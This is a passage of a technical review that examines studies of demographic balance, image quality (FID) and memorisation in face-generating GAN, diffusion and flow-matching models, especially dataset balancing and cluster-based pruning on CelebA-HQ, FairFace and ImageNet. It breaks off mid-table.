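These scores are high partly because the groups are small. Splitting the training images equally among seven age bands leaves about 43 per band in the smallest set and 1,429 in the largest, and small samples raise FID. Comparisons within a column are safer, and they show that quality differed between bands even though each had the same number of training images. At 10,000 images, the GAN's FID was 30 for people in their fifties and 44 for those aged 11 to 20.

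*Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026) also suggests that a group's size does not alone determine how well a model generates images of it. The paper examines latent diffusion models trained with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any one photograph can influence the model. Image quality fell substantially for several attributes that were fairly common in the data.

### Balanced subsets against full datasets

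*Gaussian Harmony* trained diffusion models on full and balanced versions of FairFace and FFHQ. It divided people into two genders, two age groups split at 40, and, for FairFace, three racial groups. The full FairFace data gave a better FID for every group.

| FairFace group | FID, balanced data | FID, full data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women | 22.47 | 19.78 |
| Men | 23.50 | 19.51 |
| Younger | 23.04 | 17.39 |
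| Older | 28.54 | 25.57 |
| Black | 30.59 | 24.98 |
| White | 28.06 | 24.19 |
| All other groups | 25.01 | 18.26 |

The researchers attribute the full datasets' better scores to their larger size. They don't give the sizes of the balanced sets, but FairFace's image counts limit how large its balanced set can be. Only 12,233 of its 86,744 training images show Black people, the smallest of the three racial groups, so a set with equal numbers from each group can contain at most 36,699 images, or 42 percent of the total.

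The balanced models also went through their data 50 times, compared with 30 for the full-data models. Even so, the race-balanced model would have processed about 30 percent fewer images in total at the maximum size. The worse scores could come from less varied data, less training or both, so they are not evidence that balance itself harms quality. In the GAN experiment that kept the number of images fixed, changing the racial mix barely affected FID.

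A gender-balanced set can keep up to 94 percent of FairFace's training images. Fifty passes over a set that large would have given the model more training than the full-data model received. FID still worsened by about 3 points for women and 4 for men, so the researchers probably used a much smaller set than they had to.

They also found that balancing had little effect on the mix of generated people. The models trained on balanced FairFace data still produced too many men, young people and white people, and those trained on balanced FFHQ data produced too many women and young people. Perera and Patel also found too many white faces, but their gender-balanced subsets led to the opposite gender imbalance from the one found here on FairFace, though the two studies used different parts of that dataset.

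For the balanced datasets, the researchers compared the classifier's counts with exactly equal shares rather than with its counts on real photographs. This is a weakness because any tendency of the classifier to label women as men, or older people as younger, would look like drift in the generator.

### The size of the shift with a matched classifier

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, avoided that problem by using the same classifier on both sides. They define an attribute's bias shift as

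bias shift = |share among generated images − share among real validation images|

where the classifier supplies both shares. The formula needs no view about what the ideal mix would be. But because it takes the absolute value, it doesn't show whether a shift made an imbalance larger or smaller.

They trained ADM diffusion models of different sizes and a BigGAN on about 160,000 CelebA images, keeping the dataset's natural mix, and generated 10,000 images at each checkpoint. For the large diffusion model, the average shift fell as low as 0.71 percentage points for attributes with a clear dividing line, such as gender, and 3.25 points for graded ones, such as youth. On a dataset of clothing photographs, the figures were 0.98 and 4.73 points.

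Much of the difference comes from how many faces the classifier scores close to its threshold for a label. It labels a face "young", for example, if the face's score passes the threshold. If generation shifts all the scores by a small amount δ, the share labelled young changes by roughly δ times the density of faces at the threshold. Suppose the scores for youth form a single bell curve with 77 percent of faces above the threshold. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation then changes the share by about 3 points. If the scores for gender instead form two clusters, each centred three standard deviations from the threshold, the same shift changes the share by less than a tenth of a point.

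A generator that makes skin slightly too smooth could therefore appear to produce many more young people, even though each face has changed very little. This may explain some of the age drift in the other two studies.

Zhang and colleagues sorted the attributes by this density and repeated the analysis with a second classifier.

| CelebA attribute | Type | Accuracy, first classifier | Accuracy, second classifier |
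| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Male | Clear | 98.4% | 98.7% |
| Grey hair | Clear | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Pale skin | Clear | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Blond hair | Clear with the first, graded with the second | 95.2% | 94.7% |
| Black hair | Graded | 89.9% | 89.5% |
| Young | Graded | 85.6% | 86.3% |
| Brown hair | Graded | 84.3% | 83.4% |

The two classifiers gave similar average shifts, so the overall result does not depend on which one is used. The accuracy for pale skin is misleading because few CelebA faces have that label. Only 58 percent of the faces that the first classifier marked as pale were labelled pale. A general-purpose vision-language model did much worse overall, averaging 77 percent across attributes and less than 70 percent on youth.

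Random variation from sampling 10,000 images was too small to explain the shifts, and three training runs with different random seeds generally ended at similar shares. However, the training and validation photographs show different celebrities, so any difference between those two groups of people is wrongly counted as a shift by the generator.

### Amplification in deeper models

Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) found a much larger shift in another set of CelebA models in *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*. They varied the number of encoding blocks, the stages that compress an image into a more abstract form inside the network. The training data was 58.3 percent women. The models' output was 59.7 percent women with two blocks, 62.8 percent with four and 71.2 percent with six. A two-block model with about as many parameters as the six-block one produced 59.2 percent women, which suggests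 that depth mattered more than the number of parameters.

They explain this by analogy with classifying something by its nearest neighbours. A more abstract model blends more training examples, and its output tends to follow the majority among them. If three faces were drawn at random from this dataset, most would be women 62.4 percent of the time, and with five faces this rises to 65.3 percent. In an evenly split dataset neither group has an advantage, and in the researchers' toy example a 50/50 mix stayed almost even as the blending increased.

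If that is the main cause, balancing the training data should remove both the original skew and its amplification. But that cause can't explain the drift Perera and Patel found in models trained on balanced data. It is also hard to reconcile with the small gender shift in the large model that Zhang and colleagues trained on the same dataset, so other details of the model or its training must matter too.

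The generation procedure can also affect the demographic balance of the images. When Roos and colleagues changed only the number of generation steps in an existing text-to-image model, the share of men in its portraits of a lawyer ranged from 94.9 to 98.7 percent. Zhang and colleagues found larger shifts with one standard procedure than with another, using the same trained model and no prompt.

### Why the studies disagree about GANs

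In the 2023 study, GANs stayed closer to the training mix than diffusion models did. But in the 2025 study, BigGAN shifted considerably more than the large diffusion model, although their image quality scores were similar. The experiments in the two studies differed in almost every respect.

| | Perera and Patel | Zhang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GAN | StyleGAN2-ADA, adapted for small datasets | BigGAN |
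| Diffusion model | Light version of ADM | ADM in several sizes |
| Training images | 300 to 10,000, balanced | About 160,000, natural mix |
| Image size | 256 × 256 | 128 × 128 |
| Datasets | FFHQ and FairFace | CelebA and clothing |
| Comparison for the output | Known training shares | Same classifier's labels on real images |

The choice of GAN probably matters a lot. StyleGAN2-ADA also preserved the racial mix in the fixed-size FairFace experiment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that BigGAN's larger shifts come from mode collapse (also called mode dropping).

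The diffusion models differed as well. Zhang and colleagues found that their small diffusion model shifted more than the large one and ended up about level with BigGAN. A light diffusion model might therefore drift more, as Perera and Patel saw. Poor image quality may have contributed, since their diffusion models had much worse FID scores than their GANs at 5,000 and 10,000 images. But image quality isn't the whole explanation, because their FFHQ model trained on 10,000 gender-balanced images had the best scores in its series and still produced mostly women.

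Differences between classifiers are less likely to explain the reversal. Each study used the same classifier for its GANs and its diffusion models, so to cause the reversal, an error would have to affect one type of image more than the other.

Neither result supports a general rule about GANs or diffusion models. Still, some new correction methods, including *GAMMA-FACE* (Pal, Kannan and colleagues, 2024), start from the idea that diffusion models amplify bias. *Bias and Diversity in Synthetic Based Face Recognition* (2024), however, compares three synthetic face datasets with the photographs used to train their generators and finds similar diversity in both. The experiments support the view that drift depends on the particular model, how well it was trained and which attribute is measured.

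### Separating balance from size

A group's share of a model's output is its share of the training data plus any shift the model adds, and deleting images can change both. Balancing CelebA-HQ by gender lowers the training share of women from 67 to 50 percent and removes about a third of the images. If the model adds one percentage point both before and after balancing, the share of women in its output falls from 68 to 51 percent, which removes nearly all of the original excess over an even split. If training on fewer images raises the shift to eight points, the share falls only to 58 percent, which removes more than half of the excess.

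When Perera and Patel reduced a FairFace set of Black and white faces from 28,760 images to 10,000, with equal numbers of each, the diffusion model still generated far more white faces than Black ones. They could have balanced the set while keeping 24,466 images, but they did not test a set of that size.

To separate the effect of balancing from the effect of having fewer images, an experimenter needs a third model, trained on a random subset that keeps the original mix but has as many images as the balanced set. Comparing this model with the full-data model gives the effect of size, and comparing it with the balanced model gives the effect of the mix. None of these studies included that comparison. Repeating each training run would also show how much of either difference is due to chance.

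Adding photographs avoids the loss of data. Yu, Betke and Bargal (2025), in *Data Bias Mitigation and Evaluation Framework for Diffusion-based Generative Face Models*, add large datasets of Black faces to correct a bias towards lighter skin. Like removing images, this changes the dataset's balance and size together, but it makes the dataset larger.

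## Keeping equal numbers from every image cluster: the 2024 diffusion study

In *Data Pruning in Generative Diffusion Models*, Briq, Wang and Kesselheim (2024) compared a balanced set of faces with an equally small set that kept the original proportions, which the FairFace and FFHQ studies had not done. They made both sets by clustering. The model trained on equal numbers of images from every cluster had a worse FID (42.63) than the model trained on the original proportions (34.46). They argue that FID is unsuitable for judging a balanced model. They are partly right, but the balanced model may also have produced worse images.

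### Datasets and training

Although the paper's title refers to diffusion, the researchers trained their models with flow matching. They used DiT, a transformer network designed for diffusion models, and worked on compressed images. The datasets were CelebA-HQ, with 28,000 training faces, and ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, from dog breeds to vehicles. Only the ImageNet model received labels, which gave the category of each image.

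Training lasted 220,000 steps of 32 images each on CelebA-HQ and 120,000 steps of 256 images each on ImageNet. That is about 250 passes through the full CelebA-HQ dataset and 26 through ImageNet. With nine tenths of the images deleted, the same number of steps gives ten times as many passes through the remaining images.

Pruning affected only the generator's training data. The autoencoder that compresses the images was trained on a larger set, and Briq and colleagues think this helped the pruned models keep their quality. They also tried random pruning on a GAN and on a variational autoencoder, an older type of generator, and report that both got worse immediately, but they give no scores for either.

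### Ways of choosing which images to keep

The study compared several criteria for choosing which images to remove, at pruning fractions from 0.25 to 0.9. Most came from research on classifiers, where they are used to find the most useful training examples. The researchers also reversed each criterion, keeping the images it would have deleted, to check whether its ranking was informative.

| Criterion | Images it keeps | Result on CelebA-HQ |
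| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | A random sample | Good FID at every pruning fraction |
| Loss monotonicity | Those whose error rises most often between training passes | Poor, and equally poor when reversed |
| EL2N | Those with the largest error | Worst of all at 0.9, much better when reversed |
| GraNd | Those that would change the model's parameters most | Better than its reverse |
| MoSo | Those whose removal would most affect the average error | Worse than its reverse |
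| Clustering | The most typical of each visual group | Best F-score below 0.5, but no clear advantage in FID |

Random selection compared well with the other methods on faces. Below a pruning fraction of 0.5, the reversed versions of EL2N and MoSo had a slightly better FID, but at 0.9, which leaves about 2,800 photographs, every method except random selection got much worse. Briq and colleagues reason that a random sample covers the whole range of faces, while a ranking can leave parts of it out. However, random selection's F-score, which combines precision and recall, fell noticeably at high pruning fractions, even though its FID stayed about the same.

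On ImageNet, nearly every pruning method gave better results than training on all the data, and clustering did best. With 90% of the images removed, its FID was about 5 points better than the unpruned model's. Keeping the least typical images of each group made results severely worse.

The short training may explain much of the gain on ImageNet. After 26 passes, the unpruned model was probably still improving. In longer ImageNet runs published in 2026, Briq and colleagues found that a model trained on 5 percent of the data led at first but got worse after about 170,000 steps.

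Li, Zhang and colleagues found a similar difference between datasets in *Pruning then Reweighting* (2024), which appeared two months before the 2024 diffusion study. When they kept 40 percent of the images in CIFAR-10, random selection gave an FID of 4.45 and their best selection method gave 4.31, compared with 3.66 for the full dataset (lower is better). Keeping the most typical images gave a worse score of 9.34. On ImageNet, with 20 percent of the images, the same method scored 18.49, against 51.18 for random selection. Keeping typical images therefore seems to work well for a large, varied dataset and a short training run, but poorly for a small dataset.

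### Balanced selection step by step

Balanced clustering starts with each photograph's CLIP features, which are close together for similar photographs. The k-means algorithm then divides the photographs into k clusters. It picks k centres, assigns each photograph to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its photographs, and repeats the last two steps until the clusters stop changing.

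The experimenter then counts the images in the smallest cluster, s, and keeps s images from each of the k clusters, or s × k in total. Proportional clustering keeps the same total but takes an equal percentage of each cluster, choosing the images nearest the centre. The paper doesn't state which images balanced clustering keeps, but they are presumably also the nearest.

Briq and colleagues used 24 clusters for CelebA-HQ, after trying different numbers and checking how tightly the images grouped around the cluster centres. For ImageNet they used 1,000, to match the dataset's number of categories.

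Suppose a dataset has 1,000 faces in four clusters, and 67 percent of the faces are women.

| Cluster | Images | Women | Proportional clustering keeps | Balanced clustering keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 500 | 90% | 160 | 80 |
| B | 300 | 20% | 96 | 80 |
| C | 120 | 100% | 38 | 80 |
| D | 80 | 50% | 26 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 67% | 320 (67% women) | 320 (65% women) |

Both methods delete 68 percent of the images. Balanced clustering cuts cluster A from half of the dataset to a quarter, but the share of women falls by only two percentage points because cluster C also consists of women. The effect on gender balance depends on how the clusters divide people.

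Balanced clustering also trains the model on less varied examples of the most common kinds of face than proportional clustering does. It keeps all of cluster D, including the least typical images, but only the 80 most typical images of cluster A. Proportional clustering keeps twice as many from A.

### How much data the researchers removed

The paper defines the pruning ratio in this experiment as

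pruning ratio = s × k / |S|

where |S| is the number of images in the full dataset. In the example this gives 80 × 4 / 1,000, or 0.32, which is the share kept. The share removed is 1 − 0.32, or 0.68. Briq and colleagues put the ratio at about 70 percent for CelebA-HQ and 85 percent for ImageNet, and the formula leaves it unclear whether they removed or kept those shares.

| Dataset | Average cluster | If the figure is the share removed | If the figure is the share kept |
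| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA-HQ, 70% | 1,167 images | 8,400 left, 350 per cluster | 19,600 left, 817 per cluster |
| ImageNet, 85% | 1,200 images | 180,000 left, 180 per cluster | 1,020,000 left, 1,020 per cluster |

The 2024 study probably removed 85 percent of ImageNet rather than keeping it. Elsewhere, the paper uses "pruning ratio" for the share removed, and describes a 90 percent ratio on CelebA-HQ as training on about 3,000 images. The cluster sizes also suggest removal. Keeping 85 percent of ImageNet would require at least 1,020 images in each of the 1,000 clusters, when the average is 1,200, and k-means does nothing to make clusters that even. In 2026, Briq and colleagues also used balanced clustering on CelebA-HQ, and described a pruning fraction of 0.70 as training on 30 percent of the data.

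The formula therefore seems to be missing a "1 −", and both face models in the comparison probably trained on about 8,400 photographs.

### Does the worse FID mean worse faces?

| Dataset | FID, proportional clustering | FID, balanced clustering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA-HQ | 34.46 | 42.63 |
| ImageNet | 12.82 | 12.88 |

On CelebA-HQ, balanced clustering made FID 24 percent worse with the same number of training images. Briq and colleagues argue that this is because the comparison set has the original skew, so a model gets a worse FID for producing a more even mix.

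Other work confirms that the mix of images can make FID misleading for faces. *Fréchet Wavelet Distance* (2023) describes a case on CelebA-HQ in which a diffusion model got a better FID score than StyleSwin, a GAN, although StyleSwin made better images. When FID's Inception network sorted the images into ImageNet categories, the diffusion model's category frequencies were closer to those of the real photographs.

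Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) measured such an effect in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*. They generated faces with a StyleGAN2 model trained on FFHQ and chose among them so that the Inception categories matched those of the real photographs. ImageNet has no category for faces, so the matched categories were things like bow ties and seat belts. FID improved from 5.30 to 4.70, though the images were no better. The same score computed with CLIP features improved by less than 1 percent.

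That is an improvement of 0.6 points, while the gap between the two face models is 8.2 points. The figures aren't directly comparable, because making 24 clusters equal probably changes the mix much more than this matching did. But the gap is so much larger than the improvement that the mix may not explain all of it.

The experimenters could have checked their explanation by computing FID for the selected photographs themselves, before training any models. Real photographs have no generation faults, so any difference between the balanced and proportional selections would come from which photographs each contained. If the balanced photographs scored about 8 points worse than the proportional ones, the explanation would be well supported. If they scored only 2 points worse, most of the gap would probably come from how well the models had learned. For this comparison, the paper reports only FID,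 and only against the skewed set.

A later experiment also weakens the explanation. In *The Amazing Stability of Flow Matching*, Briq, Kamp and colleagues (2026) kept half of CelebA-HQ and measured FID against the skewed training data. Balanced clustering scored better than proportional clustering, 22.80 against 25.19, so a balanced model does not always score worse against a skewed comparison set. However, keeping half the images in equal numbers requires 583 per cluster. If the smallest cluster has about 350, the later set was less evenly balanced than the 2024 one, and its penalty from the skewed comparison would have been smaller.

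Balancing could plausibly have really reduced image quality in the 2024 experiment, because the balanced set keeps less variety in the largest clusters, which count most in FID.

The nearly identical ImageNet scores are inconclusive. The ImageNet model generates the category named by the label it is given, so the labels largely determine the mix of its output, regardless of the mix in training. Balancing the clusters would then do little to change the categories it produces, so there would be little change for FID to measure.

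There is also little evidence that balancing worked on faces. Briq and colleagues show a plot in which the features of the generated faces form more even groups, and sample pictures from minority groups. They give no counts by gender, age, skin tone, hair colour or cluster. They could have assigned each generated face to the nearest of the 24 centres and calculated KL to uniform from the resulting shares. Without such counts, we can't tell how much balance improved in exchange for the worse FID.

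### Copying and lost variety under heavy pruning

Briq and colleagues looked for copied training photographs by measuring the distance in CLIP features between each generated face and the most similar training photograph, then averaging the distances.

| Images compared with CelebA-HQ's training photographs | Average distance to nearest match |
| --- | --- |
| Real photographs not used in training | 4.50 |
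| Generated, no pruning | 5.78 |
| Generated, 0.9 pruned at random | 5.60 |
| Generated, 0.9 pruned by CLIP clusters | 5.74 |
| Generated, 0.9 pruned, lowest errors kept | 5.08 |
| Generated, 0.95 pruned | About 3 |

The sharp drop at 0.95, with only 1,400 photographs left, is clear evidence of copying. At 0.9 the averages look normal, but the researchers found copied photographs when they checked individual images. Copies can easily go unnoticed in an average. If a tenth of the output were perfect copies, with a distance of zero, and the rest stayed at 5.78, the average would be 5.20, still well above the figure for unseen real photographs.

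Counting copies is more informative. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) counts a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to diffusion models trained on CelebA. With 1,000 training images, 98 percent of the generated images were eventually copies. With 10,000, the figure was 29.2 percent, so training on the 8,400 photographs in the balanced set would not by itself rule out copying. Flow-matching models can also copy their training images. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) shows them moving from new faces to full copying on small CelebA subsets.

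Whether a model copies its training images depends on how long it trains as well as how many images it has. In experiments on small greyscale faces, Bonnaire and colleagues found that good images appeared after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Copying began after roughly 300 steps per training image, or 300,000 steps for 1,000 images. Larger networks started copying sooner, so these numbers don't apply directly to the 2024 models. But if copying still starts in proportion to the number of images, deleting 90 percent of the data would make it start after a tenth as many steps.

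Repetition can't fully explain why models trained on smaller datasets begin copying their images sooner. A smaller dataset usually means more passes through each image, and *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models* (2024) criticises earlier experiments for confusing the effects of dataset size and repetition. Bonnaire and colleagues separated them by using the entire dataset at every step, so that after the same number of steps, every model had seen each of its images equally often. The models with more images still began copying later. Even so, stopping the training early prevents copying.

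Copying may also depend on which images are kept. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found that models copy images with common features first, and that models trained on more varied datasets start copying later. Keeping only the images nearest each cluster's centre removes the unusual ones. This may be why random selection let Briq and colleagues prune the most data before copying began.

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues also describe a stage, just before a model starts copying its training images, when it produces too many common features and too few rare ones. They estimated how common a face was from CelebA's 40 labels, which include baldness and lipstick. Long training on a heavily pruned dataset could therefore make a model's images less balanced, even if the dataset was perfectly balanced.

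The autoencoder can also be a source of copies. In 2026, Briq and colleagues reported that, in an early setup with a ready-made autoencoder, models trained on very few images reproduced celebrities who were not in CelebA-HQ. Searching the generator's own training photographs would miss such copies, so the team trained a separate autoencoder on each dataset.

For ImageNet, the researchers also made clusters with features from DINO, a network trained on images without labels. Above a pruning fraction of 0.75, the Vendi score for these clusters fell more sharply than their FID worsened, so the pictures still looked good but had become more alike. At 0.99, with about 12,000 images left, the researchers inspected a few samples and found copies. They did not measure distances for ImageNet because they thought searching through a million images was impractical.

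## Removing half of CelebA-HQ: gender, age, skin tone and hair colour

The 2024 study reported a worse FID for balanced clustering but didn't count the people in the generated faces by attribute. In their 2026 conference paper, Briq and colleagues give balance scores based on such counts. They deleted half of CelebA-HQ in several ways, trained a flow-matching model on each remaining half, and used another model to label 4,000 faces generated by each trained model by gender, age, skin tone and hair colour. Balanced clustering gave a more even mix on all four attributes than training on every image did, and this time its FID was also better.

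### How they chose the images

At a pruning fraction of 0.5, each model trained on 14,000 of the 28,000 faces. The generator was a small transformer with 33 million parameters, which received no labels and produced 256 × 256 pixel images. The autoencoder had been trained on all of CelebA-HQ, so the removed photographs could still influence the results.

Balanced clustering again used CLIP features and 24 clusters, but the rule for how many images to keep had changed. In 2024, the smallest cluster set the limit for all the others. In 2026, the experimenters fixed the total and divided it equally:

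quota per cluster = (1 − pruning fraction) × images in the dataset / number of clusters

For CelebA-HQ, the quota is 14,000 / 24, or about 583 images per cluster. If a cluster has fewer images than that, the method takes more from larger clusters. Within each cluster, it keeps the images nearest the centre.

For example, a dataset of 1,000 faces might have four clusters of 500, 300, 120 and 80. Keeping half of the images sets a quota of 125 per cluster, so the two small clusters fall short by 5 and 45. If the two large clusters share the missing 50 equally, the final sizes are 150, 150, 120 and 80. The largest cluster's share of the dataset falls from 50 to 30 percent, compared with 25 percent under the 2024 rule. The new rule works at any pruning fraction, but it can leave some of the original skew.

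### The mix of generated faces

The table gives each model's KL to uniform, where lower is more balanced.

| Training images | Gender | Age | Skin tone | Hair colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 28,000 | 0.044 | 0.608 | 0.123 | 0.844 |
| Half, largest gradients | 0.043 | 0.690 | 0.104 | 0.779 |
| Half, lowest loss | 0.040 | 0.104 | 0.466 | 0.858 |
| Half, proportional clustering | 0.043 | 0.664 | 0.127 | 0.619 |
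| Half, balanced clustering | 0.016 | 0.575 | 0.098 | 0.571 |
| Half, equal numbers of women and men | 0.005 | – | – | – |

The gradient and loss methods adapt two criteria from the 2024 study. They rank the photographs with a small trial model trained for about 7 percent of the full schedule.

Gender has only two values here, so its KL scores convert directly into shares of women and men. A KL of 0.044 corresponds to about 65 percent women, and 0.016 to about 59 percent. KL fell by 64 percent, but the share of women fell only from about 15 points above an even split to about 9. Balancing by gender labels came closer to an even split, at 55 to 45.

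Elsewhere in the paper, Briq and colleagues report that women make up 67 percent of the unpruned model's output, which would give a KL of 0.059. They may have used a different checkpoint or set of generated images for the two figures. If 67 percent is right, balanced clustering removed about half of the excess of women, not two fifths.

KL fell by 32 percent for hair colour, 20 percent for skin tone and 5 percent for age. The hair score can be converted to an effective number of colours, the number of equally common colours that would give the same score. The labelling prompt suggested seven answers: black, brown, blonde, red, grey, white or a mix. If the score covers exactly those seven, the effective number is 7 × exp(−KL), and it rose from 3.0 to 4.0.

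The scores depend partly on which 4,000 images were drawn, and this matters more for some attributes than for others. The gender improvement is about five times the typical difference between two samples from the same model, and the skin-tone improvement is roughly two and a half times. The paper does not give the age shares, but if five age bands held 60, 25, 10, 4 and 1 percent of the output, the KL would be about 0.55 and two samples would typically differ by 0.018. The age improvement of 0.033 could therefore be partly or wholly luck. Retraining the model could add more variation to any of these scores, and the paper reports no second training run for the balance results.

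### How much of the gain came from balancing

Comparing proportional clustering with the other two models shows how much of each change came with proportional pruning and how much came from evening out the clusters.

| Change in KL | Gender | Age | Skin tone | Hair colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All images to proportional clustering | −0.001 | +0.056 | +0.004 | −0.225 |
| Proportional to balanced clustering | −0.027 | −0.089 | −0.029 | −0.048 |
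| Total | −0.028 | −0.033 | −0.025 | −0.273 |

Hair colour improved the most in the experiment, and proportional clustering achieved 82 percent of that improvement without balancing. The smaller dataset can't fully explain this, because training on the lowest-loss half, which had as many images, gave a slightly worse hair score than training on the full dataset. Keeping typical images is a more likely cause. These images may show hair more clearly, so that the generated faces get fewer ambiguous labels, but nobody has tested this.

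Balancing produced essentially all of the gain for gender and skin tone. Results for age got worse under proportional clustering, but balancing more than offset that decline.

Briq and colleagues trained models on a random half of the dataset and report their FID, but don't include them in the balance table. Including them would have shown how shrinking the dataset affects the mix of gender, age, skin tone and hair colour when the selection doesn't favour typical images.

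Balanced clustering needs no labels, but the number of clusters the experimenter chooses also affects which attributes it balances. In a separate test that kept 30 percent of the images, two clusters gave the best image quality, measured by FD_CLIP, and divided the faces mainly by perceived gender. The researchers preferred 24 clusters so that the method would cover more attributes. With that many, a single attribute has less influence on how the images divide, which may be why gender ended up only partly balanced. The paper gives no balance scores for other numbers of clusters, so it isn't clear how much this choice matters.

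### Was balanced clustering best on every attribute?

In Briq and colleagues' table, the lowest-loss model has a lower KL for age (0.104) than balanced clustering (0.575), although they write that balanced clustering has the lowest KL on all four attributes.

The paper may have swapped the lowest-loss model's age and skin-tone scores by mistake. The model has 0.104 for age and 0.466 for skin tone, while every other model with scores for both attributes has between 0.575 and 0.690 for age and between 0.098 and 0.127 for skin tone. Even if so, its true age score would be 0.466, still clearly better than balanced clustering's.

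Balanced clustering was therefore best on gender, hair colour and, narrowly, skin tone. On skin tone it scored 0.098 against 0.104 for the largest-gradient model, a smaller gap than two samples would typically show by chance. In a plain-language summary for the conference website, Briq and colleagues claim only that their findings can make generative models "in some settings, more balanced", which fits the table better.

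The table also has no scores for combinations of attributes, so the additional blond faces could all have been women.

### How reliable the labels are

The labels came from PaliGemma, a Google model that answers written questions about images. AlDahoul and colleagues tested it, without further training, on 10,954 FairFace photographs. It correctly labelled gender in 93.6 percent of them, race (six groups) in 68.1 percent and age (five groups) in only 49.8 percent. A classifier made for FairFace got 79 percent on age. CelebA-HQ's portraits may be easier to label, and skin tone is not the same as race, but on this evidence the age labels are the least reliable.

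The gender result should hold despite errors of this size. If PaliGemma mislabelled 6.4 percent of both women and men, a measured fall from 65 to 59 percent women would correspond to a true fall from about 67 to 60 percent, so the measured improvement would be slightly too small.

*UVCGAN v2* (2023), a paper on image translation, also provides a rough check on real photographs. It describes a CelebA-HQ training split with about 18,000 images of women and 10,000 of men, or 64 percent women. PaliGemma labelled 67 percent of images as women in a training set of the same size. If the two splits are the same, the two sets of labels differ by about three points overall. Most of the gap between 67 percent and the 58 percent for CelebA would then come from a higher share of women in CelebA-HQ rather than from PaliGemma's labelling.

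Automatic labels for hair colour can be badly wrong. Briq and colleagues cite *ITI-GEN* (2023), a method for making text-to-image systems more inclusive, as a precedent for their balance test. It used CLIP to label most attributes, adding other classifiers and human checks where CLIP might be wrong. *Reproducibility Study of "ITI-GEN"* (2024) later labelled some of that method's images both with CLIP and by hand. When the method aimed for equal numbers of people with and without black hair, the KL was 0.232 by CLIP's labels and 0.020 by the hand labels, which correspond to splits of about 83/17 and 60/40 for the same 208 images. PaliGemma may label hair colour better than CLIP, but Briq and colleagues report no hand labels to compare it with.

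Briq and colleagues' comparisons between models are more reliable than the individual scores because they used the same labeller for every model's output. They have released trained models, so other researchers could generate new faces and label them by hand.

### Image quality at half the data

The next table gives the FID for each way of choosing the 14,000 images. Most of these FID values also appear in an earlier workshop paper by Briq and colleagues.

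| Images kept | FID |
| --- | --- |
| All 28,000 | 24.24 |
| Random half | 25.25 ± 0.38 |
| Proportional clustering, most typical | 25.19 |
| Proportional clustering, least typical | 27.96 |
| Balanced clustering, most typical | 22.80 |
| Balanced clustering, matching each cluster's average | 23.42 |
| Balanced clustering, least typical | 26.77 |
| Balanced clustering, spread as widely as possible | 26.94 |
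| Lowest loss | 23.49 |
| Highest loss | 33.92 |
| Largest gradients | 24.62 |
| Smallest gradients | 29.75 |

Balanced clustering gave a 6 percent better FID than training on the full dataset. When the experimenters kept the least typical images, taking equal numbers from each cluster also gave a better FID than taking numbers proportional to cluster size (26.77 against 27.96; lower is better). Balance therefore seems to improve FID on this dataset whether the images kept are the most or least typical of their cluster.

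Briq and colleagues report repeated runs only for random pruning, where three seeds gave a spread of 0.38. If the other methods vary as much, two equally good models would typically differ by about 0.5 points. The gap of 1.44 points between balanced clustering and the full dataset is nearly three times that. The lowest-loss half's 0.75-point lead over the full dataset could easily be due to chance.

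A much larger study of random variation supports this estimate. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained 25 copies of a similar flow-matching model on ImageNet, changing only the random seeds. The standard deviation of FID between copies was about 1.3 percent of the average, and they advise treating smaller gaps as inconclusive. Retraining changed FID 3.2 times as much as generating new images from the same model did, so generating more faces from one model wouldn't remove most of the uncertainty. Across all 250 evaluations, the best and worst scores differed by 6 percent, about the same as the gap between balanced clustering and the full dataset, so luck alone could produce such a gap, but only in an extreme case.

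The paper is inconsistent about which version of balanced clustering scored best. In the main text, the best version is a variant that picks images whose average, after a mathematical transformation called a kernel, stays close to the whole cluster's. But in the appendix that variant scores 23.42 and the standard version scores 22.80, the same as in the workshop paper. Chance would produce about this much difference between two single runs, so neither version is proven better.

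Picking the best of a dozen results also favours whichever method scored well by chance. Two further experiments avoid this problem because they compared only the standard balanced method with the full dataset.

| Setting | FID, all images | FID, balanced half | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main experiment, 256 × 256 pixels | 24.24 | 22.80 | 6% |
| 512 × 512 pixels | 27.06 | 24.99 | 8% |
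| Different type of autoencoder | 27.68 | 26.00 | 6% |

The different autoencoder represents each image with continuous values, while the usual one uses codes from a fixed list. Three results in the same direction are stronger evidence of a real improvement than the main experiment alone. But both additional comparisons stopped at 120,000 training steps, while models in the main experiment scored best at about 140,000. Longer training might narrow the gap if the model trained on all the images improves more slowly.

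Balanced clustering improved FID even though the comparison set had the original skew, which could have worsened the score for its more even mix. Any such effect may have been small, since the share of women changed by only about six percentage points.

Copying training photographs could also produce a good FID, because the kept photographs are part of the comparison set and each one appears twice as often in training. This seems unlikely to be the main cause, because models trained on separate random halves tended to generate similar faces from the same starting noise. If each model were mostly reproducing its own training photographs, their faces would not match.

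Briq and colleagues saw a slight trade-off between precision and recall on CelebA-HQ, but not on ImageNet. Such a trade-off is plausible for any method that keeps typical images, since the model trains on cleaner examples but fewer unusual faces. The paper doesn't report precision or recall separately for women and men, or for any other group.

FID got worse for every method when more than half of the images were removed. The results therefore support removing about half of this dataset, but not the much larger share that balancing several named attributes together would require.

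### Why the result differs from 2024

On the same dataset, balanced clustering scored 8.2 points worse than proportional clustering in 2024 but 2.4 points better in 2026. Both gaps are too large to be ordinary variation between training runs, so changes in the experiment probably explain the reversal.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
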